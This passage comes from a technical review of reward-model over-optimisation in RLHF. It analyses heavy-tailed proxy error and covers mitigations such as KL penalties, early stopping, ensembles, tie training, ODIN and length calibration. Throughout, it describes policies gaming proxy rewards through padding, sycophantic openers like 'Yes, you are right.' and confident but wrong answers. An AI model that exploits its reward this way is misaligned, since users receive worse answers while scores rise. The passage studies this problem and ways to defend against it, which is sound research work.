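Their first theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The proof constructs such a policy by making extremely high scores slightly more likely.

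For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for large t. A score above 10,000 then occurs once in a trillion answers. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises its average score by at least 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, because the policy so rarely departs from the reference. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

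If those extreme scores come from errors, the policy has gained a huge proxy reward without getting better, because almost all its answers are unchanged and the rest are probably useless. The theorem doesn't show that training would find this policy. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target, where producing a few extremely high-scoring answers may be easier than improving all the answers.

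The result for light tails is much more encouraging, but it assumes that the error is independent of the true reward. Since the proxy is their sum,

exp(proxy/β) = exp(true reward/β) × exp(error/β)

The optimal policy therefore shifts the distribution of true reward exactly as it would without the error. If true reward has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker. The error also grows, but this doesn't reduce the true reward.

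Length easily breaks the independence assumption. In the quadratic example, the proxy's error is 0.00005t², which is light-tailed. But both the error and the true reward depend on t, so a policy can't increase one without affecting the other. Kwa and colleagues give another case, which we can restate in terms of padding. Suppose answers of middling quality vary widely in how much padding they contain, while very good and very bad answers contain none. Almost all the highest-scoring answers will then be padded ones of middling quality, even though padding neither raises nor lowers scores on average at any level of quality.

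To see which case applies in practice, they scored 16,000 answers from a Llama model with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, and the string is so improbable that this would add about 13 nats of KL divergence. A better search might still find a string that is easier to exploit.

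If reward models usually have light tails, heavy-tailed error probably doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error and the true reward were not independent, meaning that features that earned undeserved reward also made the answers worse, as excess length does.

Other papers reach similar conclusions about heavy-tailed errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true reward, the proxy and the true reward are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case with dependent, heavy-tailed errors in which optimising the proxy drives the expected true reward to zero.

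*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different penalty as a remedy for heavy tails: Rényi divergence, which counts large changes in probability more heavily than KL does. Its second-order version is the logarithm of the average of π/π₀ over the policy's responses. In the example above, where the policy makes extreme answers a billion times more likely, this divergence is about 13.8 nats, compared with 0.02 for KL.

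Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty limits the reward a policy can gain from rare answers, even under heavy tails. Best-of-n sampling gives similar protection because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, stronger Rényi penalties also kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than KL did. But the heavy tails came from deliberately changing or attacking the reward, so the results don't show that ordinary reward models need the new penalty. The penalty also wouldn't help much with a steady reward of 0.01 per token, which has no heavy tail.

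### Why a low test error is not enough

A reward model can have a tiny average error and still produce a bad policy. Suppose every ordinary answer deserves and gets a score of 0, but one answer in 10,000 is a page of repeated tips that deserves −5 and gets +5. The average error is 0.001, and only about one comparison pair in 5,000 would contain such an answer. But at β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of such an answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and gives one 69% of the time. Average true reward falls from almost 0 to −3.4.

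*Regret* is the difference between the best achievable true reward and the true reward the policy achieves. Low error guarantees low regret if every answer is common enough in the data. If each answer has a probability of at least p, an average error of ε means that no single answer's error exceeds ε/p, so regret is at most 2ε/p. This guarantee is almost useless for text, because most possible answers have probabilities so small that ε/p is enormous.

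Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove general versions of both results. For a given data distribution, a sufficiently low error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow high regret. They show that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

A high correlation between reward and true quality is no safer a guarantee than a low average error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, in which the reward correctly ranks the two common ones. The third is the worst and appears only 2% of the time, but it has the highest reward, so strong optimisation moves probability towards it.

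Experiments suggest that the gap in these constructed cases also matters in practice. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models differed only in their random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning, and their accuracies on held-out comparisons were within about a point of each other. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. They disagreed more when scoring the outputs of a policy trained against one of them.

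With DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between how accurately a policy's implicit reward predicted preferences and how often its summaries won. With IPO they found a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty is the standard protection against over-optimisation, but it applies the same penalty to each nat of divergence, whether the policy is correcting facts or adding padding. In the length example, β = 0.36 stops growth at the right point, but only someone who already knew the true value of length could choose that number. The right β for length may also be too high to allow much improvement in accuracy.

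Gao and colleagues tested several strengths of penalty and found that a run with a penalty reached the same gold score as a run without one that had stopped at the same KL divergence. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. It doesn't contradict earlier findings that the penalty kept summaries short, since stopping sooner would also do that.

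For direct methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusting the KL penalty during training may work better than fixing it in advance. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO with an adaptive penalty reached a higher peak than ordinary DPO.

If a penalty works mainly like early stopping, developers could instead stop training before quality falls. They would need a separate signal to know when to stop, because the proxy reward is still rising when quality starts to fall.

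*EvalStop* (2026) stops runs when scores on separate evaluations get worse. In a simulated mix of healthy and over-optimised runs, 98% of its alarms were correct, and it stopped 1.5% of healthy runs by mistake. Stopping every run at a fixed point produced far more false alarms, and watching for the training loss to level off caught only about half as many over-optimised runs. Real evaluation scores may be harder to read than simulated ones.

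*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested early stopping in actual training, using a detector of reward exploitation to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy. GPT-4 rated the resulting policy above one trained to the end, with or without a KL penalty. But GPT-4 judges also favour longer answers. If the stopping signal or the final judge shares the reward model's bias, longer answers will look like progress and training will continue for too long.

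### Fresh labels

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, train a new reward model and continue. If answers have grown to 560 tokens, annotators get a chance to say that they are too long. The formula of Gao and colleagues predicts how much this should help. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and a and b stay the same, the final gold score rises by

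b · d · log k

Going from one round to two is therefore worth more than going from three to four.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small policy, with a gold model in place of annotators. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. These results roughly match the prediction, although the experiment didn't test the formula.

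Wolf and colleagues found that training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives they tried. Restarting from the original policy in each round was also safer than continuing from the latest one, because a policy that had over-optimised early often failed to recover, but restarting gives up some of the progress from earlier rounds. Fresh labels can only correct what annotators notice and dislike, so if annotators prefer padding, new comparisons will train the next reward model to score it highly too.

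### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by taking their average or median. A more cautious version subtracts the standard deviation of the scores to penalise answers whose scores vary widely between models. The hope is that different models make different mistakes, so an answer that exploits one won't score well on the rest.

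Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a *fine-tune* ensemble, all members start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the random seed for training on preferences. In a *pretrain* ensemble, each member also comes from a separate pretraining run. With best-of-64 sampling on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with a fine-tune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble.

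Pretrain ensembles also did best in reinforcement learning. Under strong optimisation, the larger reward model's scores often fell for policies trained against a single reward model, and fell least often for those trained against pretrain ensembles. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. Evaluation by a separate language-model judge, which was not trained on that data, showed more over-optimisation.

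Ensembles did not stop several obvious habits from spreading:

| Task | What changed during training | What the preference data looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Answers in list format rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries were only slightly longer |
| Factual news summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers | Not applicable, since the reward came from a factuality model |

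The dialogue result shows that counting features in the data can miss a bias. Lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers, yet the ensemble and three of its five members pushed the policy towards lists.

If five reward models' individual errors are independent, averaging the models divides the variance of those errors by five, but it doesn't change an error that all five share. In the earlier worked example with noisy quality estimates, the reward model put a weight of 0.37 on length. Five models with equally noisy estimates, trained on the same comparisons, would all give length about the same weight, and so would their average.

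Subtracting the standard deviation doesn't solve this either, because it only penalises disagreement between members. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty on examples far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If every member adds 0.01 per token, each gives a 560-token answer the same bonus of 5.6, which leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the penalty does nothing to offset the bonus.

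## Methods for removing a known proxy

Averaging several reward models doesn't remove a length bonus that they all share, but a developer who suspects such a bonus can target it directly. The developer can add comparisons in which length doesn't predict the winner, change how the reward model learns from existing comparisons, or correct the scores of a trained model.

### Ties with random labels

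Moya and colleagues propose tie training to correct the spurious weight that their theorem predicts. The method adds training pairs whose answers are equally good but differ in style. For the egg question, one answer might give the two boiling times in a plain sentence, and the other might put the same sentence under a heading and add two lines of filler. A coin flip decides the winner, and the pair goes into the ordinary loss with no change to the training code.

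The labels have to be random, because if the plain answer always won, the reward model would learn to penalise headings. With random labels, the average loss is lowest when the two tied answers get equal scores. If the reward model scores the padded answer 2 points higher, its loss averages 1.13 over the two possible labels, compared with 0.69 for equal scores.

In the linear analysis, ties add nothing to the winners' average leads, but they increase the average squared difference in style. If ties make up a share t of the training pairs, the fitted weights become

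w = (2/β) · (S + t/(1 − t) · S_tie)⁻¹ m

Here m and S come from the ordinary comparisons, and S_tie is zero except in the entries for style. The table shows the results for the earlier worked example with noisy quality estimates, using ties that differ in length but not in estimated quality. The last two columns show how often the model scores the better answer higher when length and quality are correlated as in training (0.6) and when the correlation is reversed (−0.6).

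| Training data | Weight on length | Weight on estimated quality | Accuracy at 0.6 | Accuracy at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.37 | 0.39 | 78.5% | 60.7% |
| 30% ties, usual differences in length | 0.24 | 0.43 | 78.1% | 67.3% |
| 30% ties, differences twice as large | 0.12 | 0.46 | 76.9% | 72.1% |

Training on ties reduces the weight a reward model gives to length but doesn't eliminate it. Ties between responses of very different lengths reduce it more than ordinary ties do. Training on ties also slightly lowers accuracy on data similar to the training set, where length was useful evidence about quality.

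To test the method on a language model, Moya and colleagues invented a set of hotels. They used DPO to train a one-billion-parameter Llama model to choose between two hotels for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other attributes, including building age, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on the labels. But in the 5,000 training pairs, better hotels almost always had newer buildings, bigger lobbies and more staff.

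Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality. One was given the best values of all seven attributes and the other the worst, and the winner was picked at random. A weaker kind of tie was also tested, in which the attributes still followed the small remaining difference in quality.

| Training data | Attributes follow quality | Attributes unrelated to quality | Attributes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
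| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| 30% strong ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| 30% weak ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

The strong ties recovered most of the accuracy lost under reversal without lowering accuracy on familiar pairs. In a separate set of runs with five random seeds, accuracy under reversal rose from 64.1% to 75.5% when 10% of the data were ties and to 86.4% when half were, so the first 10% produced just over half of the gain.

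Oddly, the model trained on strong ties did better with reversed attributes than with unrelated ones. A single leftover preference for impressive hotels would produce the opposite order. Perhaps the model kept small positive and negative weights on the seven attributes. These would cancel when the attributes move together and add noise when they don't.

Ties also helped the small neural network. When the spurious correlation was reversed, it had picked the better item only about 25% of the time, but this rose to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of its data. The benefit was hard to see in small datasets, where most of the error came from having too few comparisons.

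Both tests are easier than removing a preference for length. An experimenter can change the size of a hotel's lobby without changing its price, but adding 200 words to an answer usually changes its content. Moya and colleagues note that ties needn't be exact, provided the difference in quality is small compared with the difference in style. When nobody knows which feature is spurious, they suggest building ties from answers to different prompts, so that many style features vary at once. Their language-model experiment used only known attributes and tested choices between fixed pairs of hotels, not text that the model wrote.

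### Choosing which ties to add

Ties add to the cost of training, and many of them achieve little. In the linear model, a tie pushes the weights by

(β/2) · tanh(gap/2) · d

where d is the difference in style between its two answers and the gap is the difference in their scores. If the model already scores the two answers equally, the push is zero.

In a later paper, Moya and colleagues turn this into a selection rule. They train a model without ties, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, and keep those with the largest score gaps. Under a simplifying assumption about how the ties vary, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to gap × tanh(gap/2). A tie with a gap of 2 should then help about 76 times as much as one with a gap of 0.2.

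They tested the rule on a new version of the hotel task and on a task about emojis. In the emoji task, the safer of two answers always wins, and they inserted emojis so that the safer answer has more of them in most training pairs and fewer in most test pairs. Each tie pairs a safe answer with a copy that has no emojis. With 500 ties, selecting by gap gave 92.1% accuracy under reversal on hotels, compared with 74.6% for random selection, and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 59.3%. The rule needed only 300 ties on hotels and 500 on emojis to beat a random selection of 750.

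A rule that needs more computation uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how each tie would change the model's reliance on the spurious features. It performed about as well on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis. In linear simulations, the calculation correctly predicted that some ties would increase this reliance, because the other weights readjust after a tie is added.

If a language model introduced a mistake while padding an answer, a good reward model would score the padded version much lower, so selecting by score gap would favour that flawed pair over a sound one. Random labels would then teach the reward model to ignore the mistake. The hotel and emoji edits are too simple to show this problem, so anyone using the rule on rewritten answers should check the pairs with the largest gaps by hand.

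### Rewriting answers to change only the length

Ties train a reward model to ignore style, but rewritten answers can also train it to score answers of the same length by their content. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) starts with 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and uses GPT-4o-mini to produce about 470,000 each of two kinds of rewrite. The first changes an answer's length but keeps its meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. The second changes the content without changing the length, for example by removing details or substituting information.

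The first kind diagnoses the bias. Suppose a reward model prefers the long egg answer to the short one. The method cuts the long answer to the short one's length and scores the pair again. If the originally short answer now scores higher, the preference has flipped. Kim and colleagues count a preference as length bias when more than half of the rewrites of a pair flip it. By this test, 47% of their reference model's preferences were biased.

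For each biased pair, one method added two kinds of comparison to the training data. In the first, the short answer was preferred to a shortened version of the long answer. In the second, an original answer was preferred to a degraded rewrite of the same length. This produced about 412,000 new comparisons, which were used to fine-tune reward models with three billion parameters.

The label favoring the short answer comes from the reference model's scores. Nobody checked it with annotators, and the annotator in the original data had chosen the long answer. Matching the lengths should cancel the model's length bias, but its other errors remain. A flip can also mean that shortening the long answer removed something useful. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check that the meaning was preserved, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

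The results for the reward models themselves are weak. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%. But guessing would score 50%, so the model may have lost a bias towards length without gaining any ability to recognise the better answer. The model also scored 50.6% on the original RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, and 27.6% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%.

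Even so, the policy trained against it with PPO improved substantially.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| Trained against the original reward model | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| Trained against the corrected reward model | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

The win rates are from AlpacaEval, measured against a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The ordinary win rate rose even though the answers were nearly half as long, so the gain doesn't depend on the correction for length. It is hard to explain how a reward model so close to chance on two benchmarks could produce this improvement. Perhaps the starting policy was so wordy that rewarding concision was enough.

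### Two scores, one of which developers discard

Methods that act during training change what the reward model learns from the comparisons without changing the comparisons themselves. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two output layers, or heads. One produces a quality score, r_Q, and the other a length score, r_L. The sum of the two scores is trained to predict the annotators' choices. Developers then use only r_Q for reinforcement learning.

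Without further terms, nothing would make the two heads divide the work in this way. The full loss is

ranking loss for r_Q + r_L
+ λ_L · ( |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length) )
+ λ_O · |w_Q · w_L|

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers and the w's are the weights of the two heads. The second line pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards one. The training code adds this term once for the chosen answers and once for the rejected ones. The third line pushes the two heads to read different directions in the model's activations. Setting w_Q to zero would satisfy both extra terms, so the method fixes the size of each head's weights to rule that out.

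The experiments used about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer answer won | Accuracy when the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
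| *ODIN* | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The longer answer won in about 66% of test pairs. Based on these figures, the ordinary reward model picked the longer answer about 78% of the time and the *ODIN* model about 73%. That drop seems small, given that the correlation between reward and length fell almost to zero. A likely reason is that each training batch mixes answers to many prompts, and the correlation across prompts can differ greatly from the correlation among answers to the same prompt.

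*ODIN* trained seven-billion-parameter Vicuna policies using PPO and ReMax, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm. GPT-4 judged their answers against the starting policy's. Because GPT-4 favours longer answers, the paper plots judged quality against average length for many runs and compares the best score each method reaches at a given length. Above 210 tokens, slightly less than the starting policy's average of 220, policies trained on the quality score did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary runs had a larger tuning budget.

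Eight students also compared policies with similar average lengths and preferred the ones trained with *ODIN*. Their instructions listed brevity among the criteria, but the similar lengths limit how much this could have affected their choices. A smaller re-implementation by Kim and colleagues did poorly, with a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%.

### Making rewards look the same at every length

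Zero correlation rules out only a straight-line relationship. A reward that rises with length and then falls can have no correlation with it at all. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, therefore ask for more, namely that the whole distribution of rewards should be the same at every length. They sort answers into bins by length and train with

ranking loss + λ · sum over pairs of bins of MMD(rewards in one bin, rewards in the other)

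Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It finds the function, within a given class, whose average differs most between the two distributions, so it can detect differences in spread as well as in the mean.

Requiring scores to be independent of length is too strict if longer answers really are better on average, because the reward model's scores then can't reflect that. Wang and colleagues also tried a conditional version that applies the requirement separately to chosen and rejected answers. Chosen answers can then score higher than rejected ones even if they are usually longer.

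Neither version guarantees that padding has no effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equal distributions are necessary but not sufficient for ignoring length. In the earlier example with eggs and tax law, useful content raised the score and extra words lowered it, and the two effects cancelled within each prompt. Such a reward model could meet this condition while still penalising every added word.

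Wang and colleagues trained policies with PPO from a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. At similar lengths, both versions won more often than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. When the reward models ranked 50 answers to each prompt, the highest-ranked answers were shorter on average with larger values of λ. The paper presents these results as plots of many runs and doesn't give a single summary figure for length.

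They tested for flattery using data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. After training, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. It was 92.7% with the ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional version and 19.8% with the conditional one.

The fall to 19.8% may overstate the improvement. If every answer had the same chance of containing the phrase, that result would mean that about 97% of answers still contained it, since 0.97 to the power of 50 is about 0.2. The chance probably varies between prompts, so the true share could be much lower, but it can't be worked out from the published figure. The user's suggested answer was also correct in these prompts, so the experiment shows that the method can weaken a verbal habit, but not that it can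 stop a policy from endorsing mistakes.

A further test used the penalty to stop a policy from treating mentions of music, acting or comedy in film reviews as a sign of a positive review. The conditional version reduced this bias but lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned these topics from 72–76% to 56–61%. The unconditional version raised accuracy to 86–89% but reduced the bias less. Which version works better therefore depends on the task.

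### Separating features without naming the proxy

All the training methods so far require someone to specify the proxy. Yang and colleagues designed CausalRM to avoid this. An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. CausalRM first encodes h as two shorter lists. The list z_c is meant to hold what causes people's preferences, and z_n is meant to hold everything else. The reward head computes the score from z_c alone.

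Training combines five terms:

preference loss + a · KL(z_c) + b · reconstruction error + c · KL(z_n) − d · adversary's loss

The preference loss is the usual one, computed from z_c. The two KL terms keep each list close to random noise, which limits how much information it can carry. The reconstruction error measures how well a decoder can recover h from the two lists together, and penalizing it discourages the encoder from discarding information. The adversary is a second head that learns to predict the annotators' choices from z_n, while the encoder learns to make it fail. Yang and colleagues train the encoder against the adversary by reversing the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

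It isn't obvious why this method should remove length. If longer answers usually win, length helps predict the choices, so the preference loss pushes the encoder to keep length in z_c, and the adversary pushes it to remove length from z_n. Only the limit on how much information z_c can carry counters this, and it would remove length only if length added little to the other information in z_c. Observational preferences alone can't establish that people didn't want the extra words, whatever the training objective.

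CausalRM still did well in experiments. Yang and colleagues trained policies with PPO on mathematics problems and compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and with GoalRM, an earlier method that also changes the reward model's internal representation.

| Reward model | Reward accuracy, familiar datasets | Reward accuracy, other datasets | Policy's correct answers, familiar datasets | Policy's correct answers, other datasets |
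|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

The last two columns count correct final answers, so a judge's preference for longer answers can't affect them. GoalRM, which has no separate list for irrelevant features, also showed most of the gain over the ordinary reward model.

CausalRM's average score on correct solutions hardly changed with length, unlike the baselines' scores. But that comparison mixes easy and hard problems, so it doesn't show how padding a solution would affect its CausalRM score.

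Yang and colleagues tested a planted phrase. They put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in Anthropic's HH training data, then added it to chosen and rejected test answers equally often. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. CausalRM did better than its objective alone would suggest, because the phrase predicted the chosen answer quite well in the training data.

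### Subtracting length from a finished score

Developers can leave a trained reward model as it is and correct its scores. The simplest correction charges a fixed price per token:

corrected score = r(x, y) − α · length(y)

The best value of α depends on how hard the developer optimises, which β controls, as well as on the reward model. In the earlier example, the reward model adds 0.01 per token, and answers are best at 100 tokens above their original average. Setting α to 0.01 cancels the bonus exactly, but then the answers don't grow at all and the policy loses the useful part of the increase. The best α is about 0.0072 at β = 0.1 and zero at β = 0.36.

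In the *ODIN* experiments, this penalty improved judged quality at a given length with both PPO and ReMax, but by less than the two-headed model did. The paper suggests this is because a fixed-rate penalty can remove only a linear effect of length.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, let the price vary with length. They treat the reward model's score as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends on length. To estimate the bias at 300 tokens, they collect many scored answers, fit a straight line to scores near that length, with closer answers counting for more, and read off the line's value at 300. Repeating this at every length traces a curve, b, and the corrected score is

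r(x, y) − b(length(y))

Suppose that answers near 100 tokens score 0.5 on average and answers near 300 tokens score 1.6. Subtracting these averages lowers a short answer's score from 0.7 to 0.2 and a long answer's from 1.5 to −0.1, so the short answer now ranks higher. The method needs no new labels or training. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models, and higher length-controlled win rates for policies trained with the corrected rewards.

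In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao and colleagues introduce FiMi-RM, which also learns a curve. It starts with an ordinary reward model, trains a small second model to predict the score from length, and uses the learned relation to remove the length bias from the reward model. They tested it with DPO and best-of-n sampling, and report higher length-controlled win rates and less verbose answers.

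Subtracting the average score at each length assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If longer answers are better on average, the subtraction also removes part of the score that reflects quality. In the worked example with noisy quality estimates, the score rises by 0.60 for each standard deviation of extra length. Of this, 0.37 is the weight on length and 0.23 comes from longer answers being better. Subtracting the full 0.60 leaves a weight of −0.23 on length. On pairs like those in training, accuracy then falls from 78.5% to 66.7%, below the 75% for a model that ignores length.

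A reward uncorrelated with length is therefore different from one that gives length no weight. The same problem affects *ODIN*'s quality score and the unconditional version of causal regularisation, since both also aim to remove any overall relationship between reward and length. Accuracy fell only slightly in the *ODIN* experiments, which suggests that the problem was mild there.

### Removing a direction from the activations

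Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal activations instead of its final score. They look for a direction v in the activations that represents the bias, such as the direction that separates verbose answers from concise ones. If v has length one and h is the list of activations for an answer, the edit is

h′ = h − (v · h) v

This subtracts the part of h that lies along v and leaves the part at right angles to v unchanged. If a final layer with weights w computes the score, the score changes by −(v · h)(w · v).

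Suppose w · v is −0.8, so that verbosity lowers the score, and v · h is 2 for a padded answer and 0.5 for a concise one. The edit adds 1.6 points to the padded answer's score and 0.4 to the concise one's, which removes the padded answer's relative penalty of 1.2 points. If w · v were positive, the same formula would remove a bonus. A developer can therefore apply the edit without knowing whether the reward model overvalues or undervalues length, which matters because some recent models penalise verbose solutions.

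This edit restored most of the accuracy the AllenAI model had lost on verbose mathematics solutions. The evidence comes from scoring fixed answers. The method depends on finding a direction v that represents length and little else. If longer solutions in the examples also explain their steps better, v will partly represent good explanation, and the edit will remove credit for it.

A sparse autoencoder lets a developer choose more precisely what to remove. It rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any given text, so the developer can switch off the features that respond to Markdown. Sun and colleagues used this method for the edit that improved six reward models' hard accuracy on *RM-Bench*. Neuron-level methods apply the same idea to individual neurons and need no autoencoder, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

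### When the prompt calls for length

All of these corrections treat length the same way for every prompt, although some prompts need much longer answers than others. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu et al., 2025) makes the correction depend on whether the prompt calls for length.

In its simplest form, such a correction would be

r(x, y) − g(x) · b(length(y))

where g(x) is close to one for a prompt that a short answer would satisfy and close to zero for a prompt that needs a long one. For the egg question, the reward model would lose most of its bonus for length. For a request for a detailed guide to preserving eggs, it would keep it.

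The hard part is then estimating g. If g is estimated from recorded preferences, a prompt may seem to need a long answer only because annotators tended to pick padded answers to prompts of that kind. Ratings of whether an answer's length suits the prompt would be better evidence.

### What each method has to know

| Method | What it needs in advance | How its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie training | A change of style that leaves quality the same | Choices between fixed pairs |
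| Selective ties | A pool of such ties and a model trained without them | Choices between fixed pairs |
| Counterfactual length pairs | A language model that can change length and content separately | Fixed pairs and a policy trained with PPO |
| *ODIN* | A measure of the proxy for every answer | Fixed pairs and policies trained with PPO and ReMax |
| Causal regularisation | A measure of the proxy for every answer | Policies trained with PPO |
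| CausalRM | No named proxy | Fixed pairs and policies trained with PPO |
| Per-token penalty | The right price for a token | Policies trained with PPO and ReMax |
| Local-regression calibration | Many scored answers of different lengths | Fixed pairs and trained policies |
| FiMi-RM | The length of every answer | Best-of-n sampling and policies trained with DPO |
| Removing a direction | Examples that isolate the proxy | Fixed answers |
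| Sparse autoencoder | Internal features that respond to the proxy | Fixed pairs |

Length is easy to measure, so most of these methods suit it well. Jargon is harder to measure and vagueness harder still, which makes it difficult to use *ODIN* or a fitted curve on them. Rewritten pairs are more flexible because a language model can make an answer vaguer even if nobody can measure vagueness.

After identifying a proxy, a developer has to decide how much of its effect is legitimate, and the methods handle this differently. Labeling two answers as a tie means treating them as equally good, which someone can check by reading them. Calibration relies on the assumption that, across a whole dataset, answers of every length are equally good on average, which is often false. Ties and controlled rewrites are therefore better justified when they are practical, although the evidence from trained policies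 is so far stronger for some of the other methods.

The reported gains don't show which method works best, because the experiments start from different reward models and measure different things, including correct answers in mathematics, GPT-4's preferences and the choice of a hotel. Tie training has the largest gain in accuracy under a reversed correlation, but the hotel attributes in its training data were almost perfectly correlated with quality. That left far more to correct than in ordinary datasets, where length and preference are only modestly correlated.

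## Overcorrection and the shift to other proxies

When a correction shortens a policy's answers, the policy may drop caveats, skip explanations or agree with the user instead of arguing, and the reward model may favour some of these changes for reasons unrelated to quality. Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution* when a correction aimed at one proxy changes how much the policy exploits another without improving the answers. In *overcorrection*, the answers get worse without a change in how much the policy exploits other proxies, for example because the correction made them shorter than readers needed.

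### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To demonstrate substitution, Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a policy with three billion parameters, on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ · tokens / 100

At λ = 8, an answer loses 8 points for every 100 tokens. They trained policies for 600 steps with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. They tested the policies on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). For the trivia, each policy had to answer in its own words and state the probability that it was right, and a Claude model marked the answers.

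| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
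| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

(The brackets give 95% intervals.)

With the heaviest penalty, the policy got far fewer trivia questions right, while its stated confidence rose slightly. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the drop in trivia accuracy.

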